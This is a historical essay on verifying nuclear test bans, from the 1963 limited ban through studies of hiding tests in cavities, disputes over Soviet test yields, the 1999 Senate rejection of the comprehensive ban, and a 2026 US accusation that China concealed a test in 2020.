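Kennedy needed the Joint Chiefs' support to get the treaty through the Senate. Their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, told senators that the military could recommend it only with four safeguards:

- an extensive programme of underground tests to improve American weapons;
- modern nuclear laboratories and research programmes;
- the facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty;
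- better means of monitoring the treaty and detecting violations.

Kennedy accepted them. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that this may have won the Chiefs' favourable testimony, but "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". The director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory also made his support conditional on vigorous underground testing. Teller opposed even the limited ban, telling senators that by approving it they would "have given away the future safety of this country". This time he objected that the United States needed atmospheric tests to study weapons effects, an argument unrelated to hidden Soviet explosions.

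The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, and it came into force on 10 October. The Office of the Historian notes that the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had begun in August to prepare larger underground tests. The government also spent between $1.6 billion and $3 billion keeping ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff ready to resume atmospheric testing, until Congress ended the programme in 1993.

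The treaty worked as a public health measure. The three original parties stopped testing in the atmosphere, and fallout dropped sharply. France and China refused to sign and continued atmospheric tests for years, with China carrying out the last one in 1980.

Richards and Zavales conclude that the 1963 treaty did not constrain nuclear weapons development, at least by the superpowers. In the three decades after the treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Britain, China and India carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Governments briefly took up the verification of a comprehensive ban again in the late 1970s, but did not return to it seriously until January 1994.

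## From a possible trick to a workable secret programme

Critics of a test ban in the late 1950s proposed other hiding places besides a cavity. Physicists at RAND and at Livermore, Edward Teller's laboratory, suggested that the Soviet Union could test in outer space, possibly even behind the moon. One rocket would carry the device as far as hundreds of thousands of kilometres from the earth, and a second would carry instruments to measure the explosion and radio the results home.

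Eisenhower's science adviser set up a panel to study the idea. Wolfgang Panofsky chaired it, and Teller and Hans Bethe were members. Panofsky recalled in 2005 that the panel accepted the physics, then estimated how much money and manpower such tests would take and how likely they were to succeed. The clear implication was that the Soviet Union would have to divert so much effort from other military work that "U.S. security might be well served". Bethe and Teller, who disagreed about the test ban, both endorsed the report.

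This is the chairman's memory, more than forty years old, and it includes no figures. But later experts reached a similar view. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) describes secret testing in space as highly unlikely, because it would be complex and expensive, and the tester would struggle to get useful measurements. Suitable satellites could also detect the X-rays from a 1 kt explosion more than 100 million kilometres away.

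Albert Latter's cavity theory covered only one step of a hidden test. To gain anything from such a test, a country would also have to prepare the site unnoticed, keep the radioactive debris underground and learn something useful from the explosion. Panofsky called the cavity theory "undeniably correct" but thought that whether anyone could build the cavity in secret was a separate and important question. Three official American studies, published in 1988, 2002 and 2012, examined that question in detail.

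### Four levels of difficulty

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) considers whether monitors could reliably detect a small Soviet test if the Soviet Union tried to hide it. Whether they could depended on the test's yield.

| Level | Prospects for evasion | What monitors would need |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 kt | No credible method | Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union, satellites and other national means |
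| From 1–2 kt to 10 kt | Possible in principle, with dedicated effort | Stations inside the Soviet Union, rules for large industrial explosions and limits on opportunities for decoupling |
| Below 1–2 kt | Easier, because more kinds of rock would serve | Better ways to identify small events than existed in 1988 |
| Complete ban | Some tests would always be too small to monitor reliably | A political judgement that the treaty was worth that risk |

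The Office gave two reasons for drawing a line at 10 kt, and a critic would have to refute both. It argued that nobody could secretly build a cavity large and strong enough for such an explosion, and that even if someone did, monitors would have a good chance of detecting the muffled signal.

Below 10 kt the experts disagreed. Most thought that a good network inside the Soviet Union, backed by strict treaty rules, could monitor a limit of about 5 kt, but individual estimates ran from 1 to 10 kt. They disagreed partly about which rules the Soviet Union would accept and how much confidence the United States needed, neither of which seismology could settle. Some seismologists were more optimistic. Sykes and Evernden (1982) had argued in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* that seismic networks could monitor a complete ban even if a country took extreme measures to avoid detection.

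The Office also examined an older proposal to hide a test behind an earthquake. A Norwegian station had by chance recorded something close to this, when waves from a large earthquake in the eastern Soviet Union arrived about a minute before those from a Soviet nuclear explosion of roughly half a kiloton. The explosion is invisible on the ordinary recording, but it stands out once analysts filter out the slow vibrations. An evader would also have to keep a device ready until a suitable earthquake happened.

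The Office thought that decoupling a test of a few kilotons would be difficult and expensive, and that the tester might never be sure of escaping notice. But it accepted that a country might carry out a few small tests without anyone identifying them.

### Does the whole scenario work?

The National Academy of Sciences took up the question after the Senate rejected the 1996 treaty. Its committee, which included a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, listed ten questions that a country planning a decoupled test would have to answer. The answer to some was clearly yes, and specialists were confident they could solve others in their own fields. But the committee thought the real issue was "whether the scenario as a whole can be made to work".

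A simple calculation suggests a limit of about 7 kt for hidden tests. The treaty's monitoring network could detect a tamped explosion of about 100 tons across most of the northern continents. If a cavity weakened the signal by a factor of 70, as at the small Sterling test of 1966, a 7 kt explosion would look like a tamped one of 100 tons. The National Academy of Sciences rejected 7 kt as implausible because the tester would have to overcome so many obstacles at once. It concluded that no country could confidently hide a test larger than 1 or 2 kt.

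The committee did not calculate how the obstacles reduced 7 kt to 1 or 2 kt. The lower figure is an expert judgement, so a sceptic could accept all the measurements and still prefer a higher one. The committee acknowledged that specialists had found it hard to agree on a maximum.

Some people had argued that a cavity could hide a 20 kt explosion, or even a 50 kt one. Even setting aside the listed obstacles, these claims and the similar one about 70 kt fail because the network would detect the muffled signals.

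The only other underground scenario that this committee and its 2012 successor took seriously was disguising a nuclear test as mine blasting. Mines usually fire a large blast as a rapid sequence of small charges, so a single nuclear explosion of any size looks different. Frequent blasting also gives seismologists many normal signals to compare with a strange one. To hide a one-kiloton test this way, a tester would also need a cavity and would face the difficulties of both methods.

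The 2002 committee also asked what a country could learn from tests small enough to hide. Russia and China had the best chance of concealing tests, but they already had thoroughly tested advanced weapons, so a few small explosions would add little to the threat they posed. Less experienced countries had more to learn but were less likely to keep a test secret, and they could not develop thermonuclear weapons with explosions below 1 or 2 kt. The National Academy of Sciences concluded that the United States would lose very little of the treaty's benefit if other countries tested secretly within these limits. This conclusion concerns American security, and a neighbour of the testing country might assess the threat differently.

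### The 2012 judgement

Ten years later the National Research Council went further and argued that decoupled tests of 1 to 10 kt, with decoupling factors of 50 to 100, were "not credible for countries of concern to the United States", and that existing monitoring would probably detect them.

This wording comes from a subcommittee of seismologists, in an appendix that relies at several points on Lynn Sykes's analyses. The main committee was more cautious. It considered evasion credible below "a few kilotons" worldwide, and up to a few hundred tons at well-monitored places. "A few kilotons" overlaps with the range the subcommittee had dismissed, so the phrase "not credible" on its own makes the study's conclusion sound more certain than it was.

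The obstacles in the appendix fall into five broad groups. The first is geology, since only some countries have suitable rock, and real rock is seldom as uniform as it is in calculations.

The second is secrecy. A test programme needs people with many different skills, all of whom would have to keep quiet, and the work would have to escape detection by satellite. In 1977 the Soviet Union alerted the United States to what looked like South African preparations for an underground test in the Kalahari desert, and the resulting pressure prevented further activity at the site. American intelligence had missed the preparations, so the episode shows that outsiders can discover a planned test, but also that a capable intelligence service can overlook one.

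The tester must also contain the radioactive material. A cavity muffles the seismic signal but does not reduce the radioactivity, and the methods that testers developed to contain tamped explosions mostly do not work for decoupled ones. Even the experienced Soviet programme often failed to prevent leaks. According to Russian papers cited by the National Academy of Sciences, radioactivity escaped from every underground test at Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet Arctic site, and from about half of those at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

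A fourth difficulty is predicting the signal. The tester has to know in advance how well the cavity will muffle the explosion, and the computer models failed to predict this for Azgir. The device might also explode with more force than its designers expected.

Finally, most weapons development requires several tests, and the risk of discovery grows with each one. The National Research Council calculated that even a tester with a 90 per cent chance of hiding each explosion has only a 73 per cent chance of hiding three in a row.

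The council also pointed out that an evader would have to stay well below a monitor's detection limit. Monitors usually quote the yield at which they would detect nine explosions out of ten. A government that feared exposure would want them to detect no more than one in ten, and would have to reduce the yield to about a third of the quoted figure.

### The evidence on the other side

The council names Turnbull and Leith among those who proposed that a country could hide tests well above 1 kt in large cavities. They could point out that industry already builds very large underground storage spaces. Stevens and colleagues calculated in 1991 that a salt cavity would still strongly muffle an explosion much too powerful for it. The council replied that the Azgir measurements contradict this. It also cites Turnbull for the general view that decoupling is impractical above 10 kt, so the serious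 disagreement was about yields between 1 and 10 kt.

Turnbull also claimed that the Soviet Union had carried out two evasive tests in mines, in 1972 and 1979. The council answered that instruments had detected both. The first, of 2.1 kt, registered at 47 stations at magnitude 4.6, far too strong for a muffled explosion. The second, of about 0.3 kt, took place in a Ukrainian coal mine, and a seismic array in Norway recorded it at magnitude 3.3.

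The second case is less reassuring than the council suggests. Ringdal and Richards published their analysis of the Norwegian recording in 1993, a year after *The New York Times* had reported the explosion. Their analysis shows that the signal was in the archive, but not that anyone in 1979 recognised it as a nuclear test.

Semipalatinsk, the best-known Soviet test site, offers a similar warning. Western seismologists had identified most of the underground tests there from distant recordings. After the Soviet Union broke up, they gained access to archives from stations in Central Asia and found 26 more nuclear explosions, most of them below 1 kt. These closer stations had recorded the explosions, which supports the case for a dense network, but many years of small tests had gone unrecognised in the open scientific literature.

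The National Research Council judged that no known method could detect the smallest tests, called hydronuclear tests, from a distance. Such a test releases nuclear energy equivalent to at most about 100 kilograms of high explosive. The United States carried out 46 of them in secret during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, to check that weapons were safe against accidental detonation. Eisenhower had ruled that they did not count as nuclear weapon tests. Soviet and Russian scientists reported about 90 of their own.

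For these tests, the committees argued instead that hiding them would bring little advantage. The 2012 committee found no significant benefit from tests below one ton, though it thought they might help Russia somewhat in maintaining or modernising its weapons. This argument rests on the judgement of weapons experts, and better seismometers cannot confirm or refute it.

The argument from repetition has exceptions too. A country given a proven design by a more advanced one might need only one test, to check that it had copied the design correctly. An established nuclear power might also need only one, to confirm that it had fixed a fault. Either government might accept a risk for a single test that it would not accept for a long series.

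### Multiplying the odds

Neither committee estimated the chance of overcoming each obstacle, but invented numbers can illustrate the reasoning behind their judgements. Suppose a secret test requires nine independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success. The chance that all nine succeed is 0.8⁹, or about 13 per cent. The plan would probably fail, even though a specialist in any one step could truthfully say that the step would probably work.

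The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as some further invented cases show.

| Assumption | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nine independent steps at 80% | 13% |
| The same, but the state can retry each step once | 69% |
| Nine independent steps at 95% | 63% |
| Equal chance of a skilled state (95% a step) or an unskilled one (65% a step) | 33% |
| All nine steps succeed or fail together, at 80% | 80% |
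| Eighteen independent steps at 80% | 2% |

In practice the steps are unlikely to be independent. A government with experienced engineers, remote territory and strict control over its people would do better at most of them. In the fourth case the average chance at each step is still 80 per cent, but the overall chance is two and a half times the original 13 per cent, because a state that is good at one step is good at the others. An average across all countries is therefore a poor guide to Russia or China, which the 2012 committee considered the most capable of hiding a test.

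A determined state can also improve its odds. It can practise with chemical explosives, choose a smaller yield or give up a poor site and look for another. An abandoned site counts as a failure in the calculation but may go unnoticed, so a 13 per cent chance of success does not mean an 87 per cent chance of being caught. Trying again is harder once the work is visible or radioactive gas has escaped.

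The last row shows what happens when an analyst pads the list. Splitting one obstacle into two should make each part easier to overcome, since together they are no harder than before. An analyst who keeps the figure at 80 per cent for each part can make any plan look hopeless by describing it in more detail. This matters because the official lists grew from ten questions in 2002 to about thirty in 2012, although the National Research Council found that scientists had learned relatively little about decoupling in those years. Some of the thirty were alternatives, because a tester would use either salt or hard rock and would not face the problems of both.

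The same arithmetic applies to the monitors. They have to detect a signal, match the recordings from different stations, locate the event, identify it as a nuclear explosion and work out who was responsible. An evader might escape if any of these steps failed. An on-site inspection under the 1996 treaty would also need the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council. But the monitors have several independent ways to discover a test, including seismic stations, air samplers, satellites and informers, and an evader has to defeat all of them.

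The list of obstacles is most persuasive when each one could expose or ruin the test by itself and when solving one does not help with the others. Containment and prediction of the signal nearly meet these conditions, because a cavity that muffles an explosion perfectly may still leak. Even then, the calculation gives no reliable figure for the chance of success. A government planning a secret test could not reliably estimate its chances either, because it could not rehearse the full explosion without risking discovery and would not know everything that other countries' instruments could detect.

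## How much certainty a treaty needs: the disputes of 1974 to 1999

All three official studies of hidden testing conceded that a state might be able to hide a very small explosion, so governments had to decide how much undetected cheating they could tolerate. From 1974, much of the American argument about this was over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited tests to 150 kt. Monitors could easily detect a Soviet test of about that size and identify it as nuclear, but they also had to estimate its size.

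### Competing standards

The strictest standard requires monitors to catch every violation. In *Seismic Verification of Underground Explosions*, a paper from the Livermore weapons laboratory, Glenn (1985) called a verifiable complete ban "a contradiction in terms" and wrote that no technology could give "absolute assurance" that nobody had set off a very small explosion. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, likewise said in 1999 that he did not believe "that the zero level is verifiable".

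Verification specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because they regarded it as an absolute that nobody could attain (Congressional Research Service, 1982). They spoke instead of "adequate" verification, the official American requirement in the 1970s, and graded it in five levels of confidence from very low to high.

Verification could also count as adequate if it deterred violations. Milburn and Watman (1979), in *SALT II*, a paper for a mock Senate hearing on the missile treaty of that name, defined adequate verification as making timely discovery likely enough "to deter a significant violation". Under this standard, monitors may miss some violations, as long as a government considering one expects to lose more from exposure than it could gain. The CIA's member of the Bethe panel had argued much the same in 1958.

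The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification, which was meant to be a stricter test with more emphasis on on-site inspection. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, defined the new term in 1988 at hearings on the INF Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. If the other side broke the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States had to detect the violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The Arms Control Association's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, which quotes this definition, adds that Secretary of State James Baker extended it at the hearings on START, a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, to include detecting "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk.

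According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a press report of Nitze's testimony, he acknowledged that the Soviet Union could hide some missiles, but said it could keep a militarily significant secret force only "at great cost and risk". He was relying on deterrence as well as detection.

American intelligence agencies used a statistical standard, under which high confidence in their monitoring meant they could detect 90 per cent of violations, medium confidence 50 per cent and low confidence 10 per cent. For a test ban, they applied these percentages to explosions of a stated yield, whether or not such explosions would matter militarily. An agency could therefore truthfully report low confidence in detecting tests that Nitze's standard would allow it to miss.

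The risk of exposure deters violations only if exposure has consequences, and critics of arms control doubted that it did. *The Verification Issue*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, argued that Soviet violations had not been deterred and had often been militarily significant. Its main example was the SS-25, a new long-range missile that it said broke the SALT II agreement. Better seismometers could not resolve this objection, because it concerned what the United States would do after detecting a violation.

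### The value judgement

In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment argued that calling a treaty verifiable or unverifiable requires a value judgement. People who accept the same measurements, as Teller and Bethe did in 1960, will still require different amounts of monitoring if they disagree about the value of nuclear weapons or about Soviet motives.

The Office compared a treaty to an agreement that keeps two parties on opposite banks of a river. When the river freezes, each may be tempted to cross. The thinness of the ice represents the ability to detect cheating, the depth of the water represents the penalty, and the prize on the far bank represents what a cheat would gain. Even fairly thick ice will discourage crossing if the water is deep and there is nothing worth having on the far side, but the ice has to be very thin if the water is shallow and the prize is valuable. Each side has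 to guess how the other sees the prize and the penalty. The Office thought that a country unsure of its rival's thinking would probably demand more monitoring than it needed to deter cheating.

The Office accepted Glenn's point about very small explosions but not the conclusion. It thought a complete ban could still be adequately verifiable if the ban's advantages outweighed the importance of the tests that monitors might miss. Some politicians had already made that comparison. One senator, quoted in the Congressional Record for 1973, found it "hard to see" how cheating at low yields could matter much to security, since strategic weapons were ten times more powerful.

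A government could also set a high standard for verification because it did not want a treaty. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives an example from the missile talks of around 1970. President Nixon told his chief negotiator to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, though he must have known that Moscow would almost certainly refuse. Soviet negotiators used a similar tactic when they called for general and complete disarmament. SIPRI still concluded that the two sides genuinely disagreed about inspection. The Americans thought a promise to disarm was empty without it, and the Soviet side regarded inspection without disarmament as espionage.

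The Reagan administration's testing policy shows why it is hard to tell a real concern about verification from a pretext. The administration said the treaties under consideration were not effectively verifiable. But it also said some testing would "continue to be required" as long as the United States relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack. On that view, even a perfectly verified ban would have been unacceptable.

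### A limit without its data

American and Soviet negotiators wrote the threshold treaty in Moscow in five weeks in 1974, but left the yield limit to their leaders, who chose 150 kt. Ifft, the deputy head of the American delegation, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that both sides knew how uncertain yield estimates from distant seismometers would be. They therefore agreed to exchange the yields and locations of some earlier tests, along with details of the rock, so that seismologists could calibrate their estimates.

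The two governments were to exchange these data only when they ratified the treaty, and the US Senate did not approve it. From 1976 both countries said they would respect the limit anyway, but they lacked the information that everyone considered essential for monitoring it. American critics opposed ratification partly because nobody could measure Soviet yields well enough, yet ratification would have released data to improve the measurements. The critics' one good reply was that the 1974 treaty gave the United States no independent way to check the yields the Soviet Union reported.

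Without calibration, seismologists still had to estimate Soviet yields from experience in Nevada. The rock deep beneath the Nevada test site is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is old, cold and solid, so it transmits seismic waves well. According to formulas seismologists later published for the two sites, a 150 kt explosion in Kazakhstan produces the same seismic magnitude as one of about 470 kt in Nevada.

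American analysts corrected for this difference, but British analysts made a larger correction for the rock and so estimated lower Soviet yields. Ifft writes that these "yield wars" went on for years, until specialists accepted that the British estimates were more accurate. Glenn, who did not favor a complete ban, also named the stronger Soviet signals as a principal factor in the controversy over alleged violations.

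### Ten tests over the line

By 1988 the Soviet Union had carried out more than 200 nuclear explosions since signing the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that about ten of them could have central estimates above the 150 kt limit, depending on the method. A central estimate is the most likely yield within a range of possible values. If a state tests at exactly 150 kt, about half of the central estimates should come out too high, so twenty such tests would produce about ten apparent violations.

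The Office also reported that when analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about the same number appeared to exceed the limit. All the Soviet and American estimates fell within the range that ordinary measurement error would produce if every test had been at or below 150 kt. Several statistical studies, one of the earliest from Livermore, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with compliance.

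The White House reached a different conclusion, and in March 1987 President Reagan told Congress that a number of Soviet tests "constitute a likely violation" of the treaty. "Likely" had a fairly specific meaning in such reports. The Arms Control Association compares it to the civil-court standard of more probable than not. An unqualified "violation" was closer to proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a "possible violation" was closer to a case that a prosecutor was unsure about bringing. By then, conservative newspaper columnists had been publishing leaked accusations of cheating for years. Ifft writes that government scientists could not refute them because the same data could support an estimate on either side of 150 kt.

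The two governments had foreseen part of this problem. Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the governments had agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches" a year would be a reason for consultation but not a violation. The Office compared the treaty's limit to a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, under which police do not ticket a driver measured at 58.7. By that standard, a central estimate would have to reach about 180 or 190 kt before anyone concluded that a violation was likely.

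Some two decades after the charge, Ifft wrote that it was still unknown whether the Soviet Union had ever exceeded the limit, and that the United States may have done so by accident. This is compatible with the statistical studies, because the pattern of 200 estimates can show that a country was not regularly testing far above 150 kt but cannot show that every test stayed within the limit.

### Can a cheat exploit measurement error?

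In October 1986 the administration agreed to put the threshold treaty before the Senate again, after the House of Representatives had voted to stop funding American tests above 1 kt if the Soviet Union also stopped. At the hearings in early 1987, Robert Barker of the Defense Department testified that American estimates of Soviet yields had "about a factor-of-two uncertainty". He said a test estimated at 150 kt might "with 95 percent probability" have a yield as high as 300 kt or as low as 75 kt.

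The Office called this testimony misleading because it made a 300 kt test sound as though it would almost certainly pass for a legal one. A factor-of-two uncertainty means that the true yield has a 95 per cent chance of lying between half and twice the estimate, and values near the middle are much more likely than values at the ends. The chance that a 300 kt explosion would register as 150 kt or less is under one in 40. The chance that three such explosions would all register that low is about one in 64,000.

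The width of the range also depends on how sure the analyst wants to be, as the Office showed for a test measured at 150 kt.

| Chance that the true yield is in the range | Factor of 2 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75–300 kt | 100–225 kt | 115–195 kt |
| 80% | 96–236 kt | 116–195 kt | 126–179 kt |
| 50% | 118–191 kt | 130–173 kt | 138–164 kt |

A witness could make the worst of these systems look like the best by quoting its 50 per cent range alongside the best system's 95 per cent range.

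Whether a cheat can exploit uncertainty in yield estimates depends on whether the error is random or systematic. Random error changes from one measurement to the next, so a government planning a 300 kt test cannot know whether the estimate will be too high or too low. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan suggested at one hearing that such a test might show up as 450 kt, and Livermore's director of verification, Milo Nordyke, agreed that an evader would have to consider this. Systematic error pushes every estimate in the same direction, but the Soviet government could exploit it only if the Americans were underestimating Soviet yields and it knew they were. In the case Congress was debating, American analysts who allowed too little for the effect of the rock in Kazakhstan overestimated the yields instead.

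The argument is convincing for a series of tests far above the limit, but weaker for one or two slightly above it. The Office conceded that a country might risk going slightly over the limit a few times and, if challenged, blame an inaccurate prediction of the yield. It therefore advised governments not to set a limit just below a yield at which tests become especially useful.

The American government had meanwhile become stricter about uncertainty. In 1974 it had accepted a factor of two, but by 1987 it wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy claimed for an American method called CORRTEX. Many people suspected that the government had chosen the new standard to fit CORRTEX. The Office objected that a standard should be based on the protection a country needs, not on what a favoured device can achieve. It also reported that seismologists could approach the same accuracy from a distance if both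 countries calibrated their test sites. CORRTEX could measure only tests that the host country had announced, so it could not detect secret ones.

### Instruments at the test sites

In 1977 President Carter reopened talks with the Soviet Union and Britain on a complete test ban. The delegations discussed seismic stations on one another's territory and on-site inspections by request. That year the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, announced a halt to nuclear explosions for civil purposes. These explosions had been a serious obstacle to a ban because any of them might yield military knowledge. But the talks stalled in 1980 without a treaty, and President Reagan later cancelled them.

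Private scientists got instruments to the test sites before either government did. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations near the main test site in each country. American and Soviet scientists would run them together and publish the data. The Soviet Union had paused nuclear testing at the time, so the stations in Kazakhstan had no Soviet nuclear tests to record at first. Instead, Soviet engineers set off chemical explosions of known size to calibrate the stations. One station clearly recorded a 10-ton charge from 255 km away, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at the same time.

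Three stations near one test site could not show how well a network would cover the whole Soviet Union, and seismologists continued to disagree about that. But the stations had provided measurements from inside the country, which American governments had wanted since 1958. The Office of Technology Assessment proposed gathering more in stages. The two countries could begin with a 10 kt limit, build a network designed to monitor explosions as small as 1 or 2 kt, and lower the limit as they learned how the network performed.

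Official access followed quickly. In July 1987 Soviet negotiators invited American scientists to measure a test in Kazakhstan with both CORRTEX and seismometers. For CORRTEX, engineers lower a cable into a hole beside the device. The shock wave crushes the cable as it travels upwards, and scientists calculate the yield from the wave's speed. The two sides tried both methods the next year, when Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August and Americans measured one in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

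New protocols then required each country to announce every test in advance. The other country could use CORRTEX on explosions above 50 kt, inspect the sites of those above 35 kt and operate three seismic stations on the tester's territory. Ratification went smoothly after that, according to Ifft, and the treaty came into force on 11 December 1990, more than sixteen years after it was signed. Soviet scientists monitored two American tests under the new rules, but the Americans never monitored a Soviet one because Mikhail Gorbachev stopped testing in 1991.

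### The design of the 1996 treaty

In January 1994 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva instructed its negotiators to produce a complete ban that was "multilaterally and effectively verifiable", according to the mandate reprinted by the Acronym Institute. The treaty that opened for signature in September 1996 uses nearly the same words in its preamble, but does not say how small a test the monitors must be able to detect.

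The negotiators set a goal that the International Monitoring System should detect explosions of about 1 kt anywhere in the world with high confidence, provided that nobody tried to hide them. The plan called for 337 facilities, including seismic stations, underwater microphones, detectors for low-frequency sound in the air and 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive material. The system exceeded this goal in October 2006, when 22 of its seismic stations recorded a North Korean test of 0.6 kt.

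Once the treaty is in force, a country can ask another to explain a suspicious event, or request an on-site inspection at short notice. Inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometres, five times the area the Soviet Union proposed in the early 1960s. None of this is available yet, because 44 named countries must ratify the treaty first. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008) counted 35 that had.

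The American government also set its own standard in a presidential directive, which called for the ability to identify "evasively conducted nuclear explosions of about a few kilotons" across broad areas of the world and to establish who was responsible. The government planned to meet this standard by combining the international network with satellites and other national means. The standard followed Nitze's approach, since it allowed monitors to miss tests too small to matter much.

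### The Senate vote of 1999

On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Approval needed 67. Sykes, who had helped negotiate the 1974 treaty and supported the new one, describes the campaign from the losing side in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate* (2000). Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, had kept the treaty off the Senate floor for two years, then scheduled a vote with about two weeks' notice. Opponents had been preparing in secret for months, while the Clinton administration had put nobody in charge of winning support.

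Lott told the Senate that a cavity could hide a 70 kt test, the claim that the National Research Council later called doubly false. According to Sykes, no one in the debate challenged it. Senator Jesse Helms made a similar claim about 60 kt and said that every country of concern to the United States could muffle its tests. But in a joint statement published a week before the vote, the American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America had said that muffled tests were credible only for countries with long testing experience, and only up to a few kilotons. They added that no country could count on hiding a whole programme.

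The CIA's deputy director was the only witness to testify specifically on verification, and he did so in a closed session. Ten days before the vote, *The Washington Post* had reported that the agency could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure Russia was complying. The article mentioned two suspicious events that September at the Novaya Zemlya test site. Norwegian instruments had detected nothing on the date later given for one of them. Sykes calculated from this that any explosion must have been smaller than about one ton, or about 15 tons if Russia had muffled it. The CIA was right that it could not rule out a test that small, but Sykes argued that Russia could have learned no more from such a test than from experiments the treaty allowed.

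The agency had also raised a false alarm two years earlier. In August 1997 it reported that Russia had probably carried out a nuclear test, and American diplomats complained to Moscow. Seismologists in four countries identified the event as a small earthquake under the Kara Sea, well away from the test site. American analysts had seen what looked like test preparations at the site, and two days later they first located the event using only two stations. In November the CIA conceded that the event was not nuclear but still would not call it an earthquake. Analysts who try to catch every test will accuse innocent countries more often, a problem that supporters of the strictest standard seldom mentioned.

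Two physicists gave opposing testimony on the treaty, disagreeing mainly about the value of very small tests. Sidney Drell said the United States could verify the treaty effectively, because monitors would detect any testing that threatened American security in time for the country to respond. Paul Robinson, the director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, said the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it gave up all tests while other countries experimented up to the limit of detection.

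Opponents also objected for reasons other than verification. Many doubted that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing them, even with the government's laboratory programme for that purpose. Several senators thought the existing treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons was enough. Sykes believes that arguments about verification and reliability had long been proxies for a larger disagreement about how to prevent nuclear war, and that many supposedly undecided senators had made up their minds before the hearings began.

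## The 2026 accusation that China hid a test

Critics of a test ban had argued since 1959 that a country could hide a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a cavity, a method called decoupling. On 6 February 2026, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling "to hide their activities from the world". The conference issued his speech as *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. DiNanno gave no yield for that test and mentioned "hundreds of tons" only when describing tests that he said China was preparing.

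According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), the United States had never before directly accused China of violating the 1996 treaty. In August 2019 the State Department had said only that China "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018. In a 2020 report quoted by The Independent, it said that extensive digging and other activity at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, raised "concerns". By contrast, DiNanno said the U.S. government "is aware" that China had tested, and did not state a level of confidence.

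### The replies

Robert Floyd, head of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, which runs the treaty's monitoring network, replied the same day. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), he said the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at that time. He added that it could detect tests of about 500 tonnes or more.

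China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said on 11 February that Floyd's findings "fully" demonstrated that the charge was groundless (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). The findings did not demonstrate this, because a network with a 500-tonne limit cannot rule out a smaller test, or a larger one in a cavity.

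Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the first details on 17 February. A station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes Yeaw as saying there was very little chance that it was "anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion". He also ruled out an earthquake and mine blasting, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*. Yeaw said China had muffled the explosion, but he would not estimate its size.

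The same day, CTBTO (2026) reported in a second statement that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC on 22 June 2020. Both were "far below" the 500-tonne level, and Floyd said that nobody could confidently identify their cause from these data alone. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd had not mentioned them earlier. The two statements are compatible, since the first denied only that the network had recorded something resembling a test. But the first statement, which Li Song relied on, gave the impression that the network had recorded nothing.

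### What the recording shows

Ten Chinese tests between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5, according to RCTWG (2026), a Californian tsunami group. Even the smallest shook the ground roughly 140 times as hard as the 2020 event.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found the 2020 signal independently. In a statement that Liang quotes, it said the P-waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Explosions typically produce this pattern, but an earthquake can appear to do the same, particularly when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute" the charge. Osugi reports that NORSAR put the size at 3 to 15 tonnes. NORSAR's Ben Dando told Brumfiel that a much larger explosion in a cavity could give the same signal.

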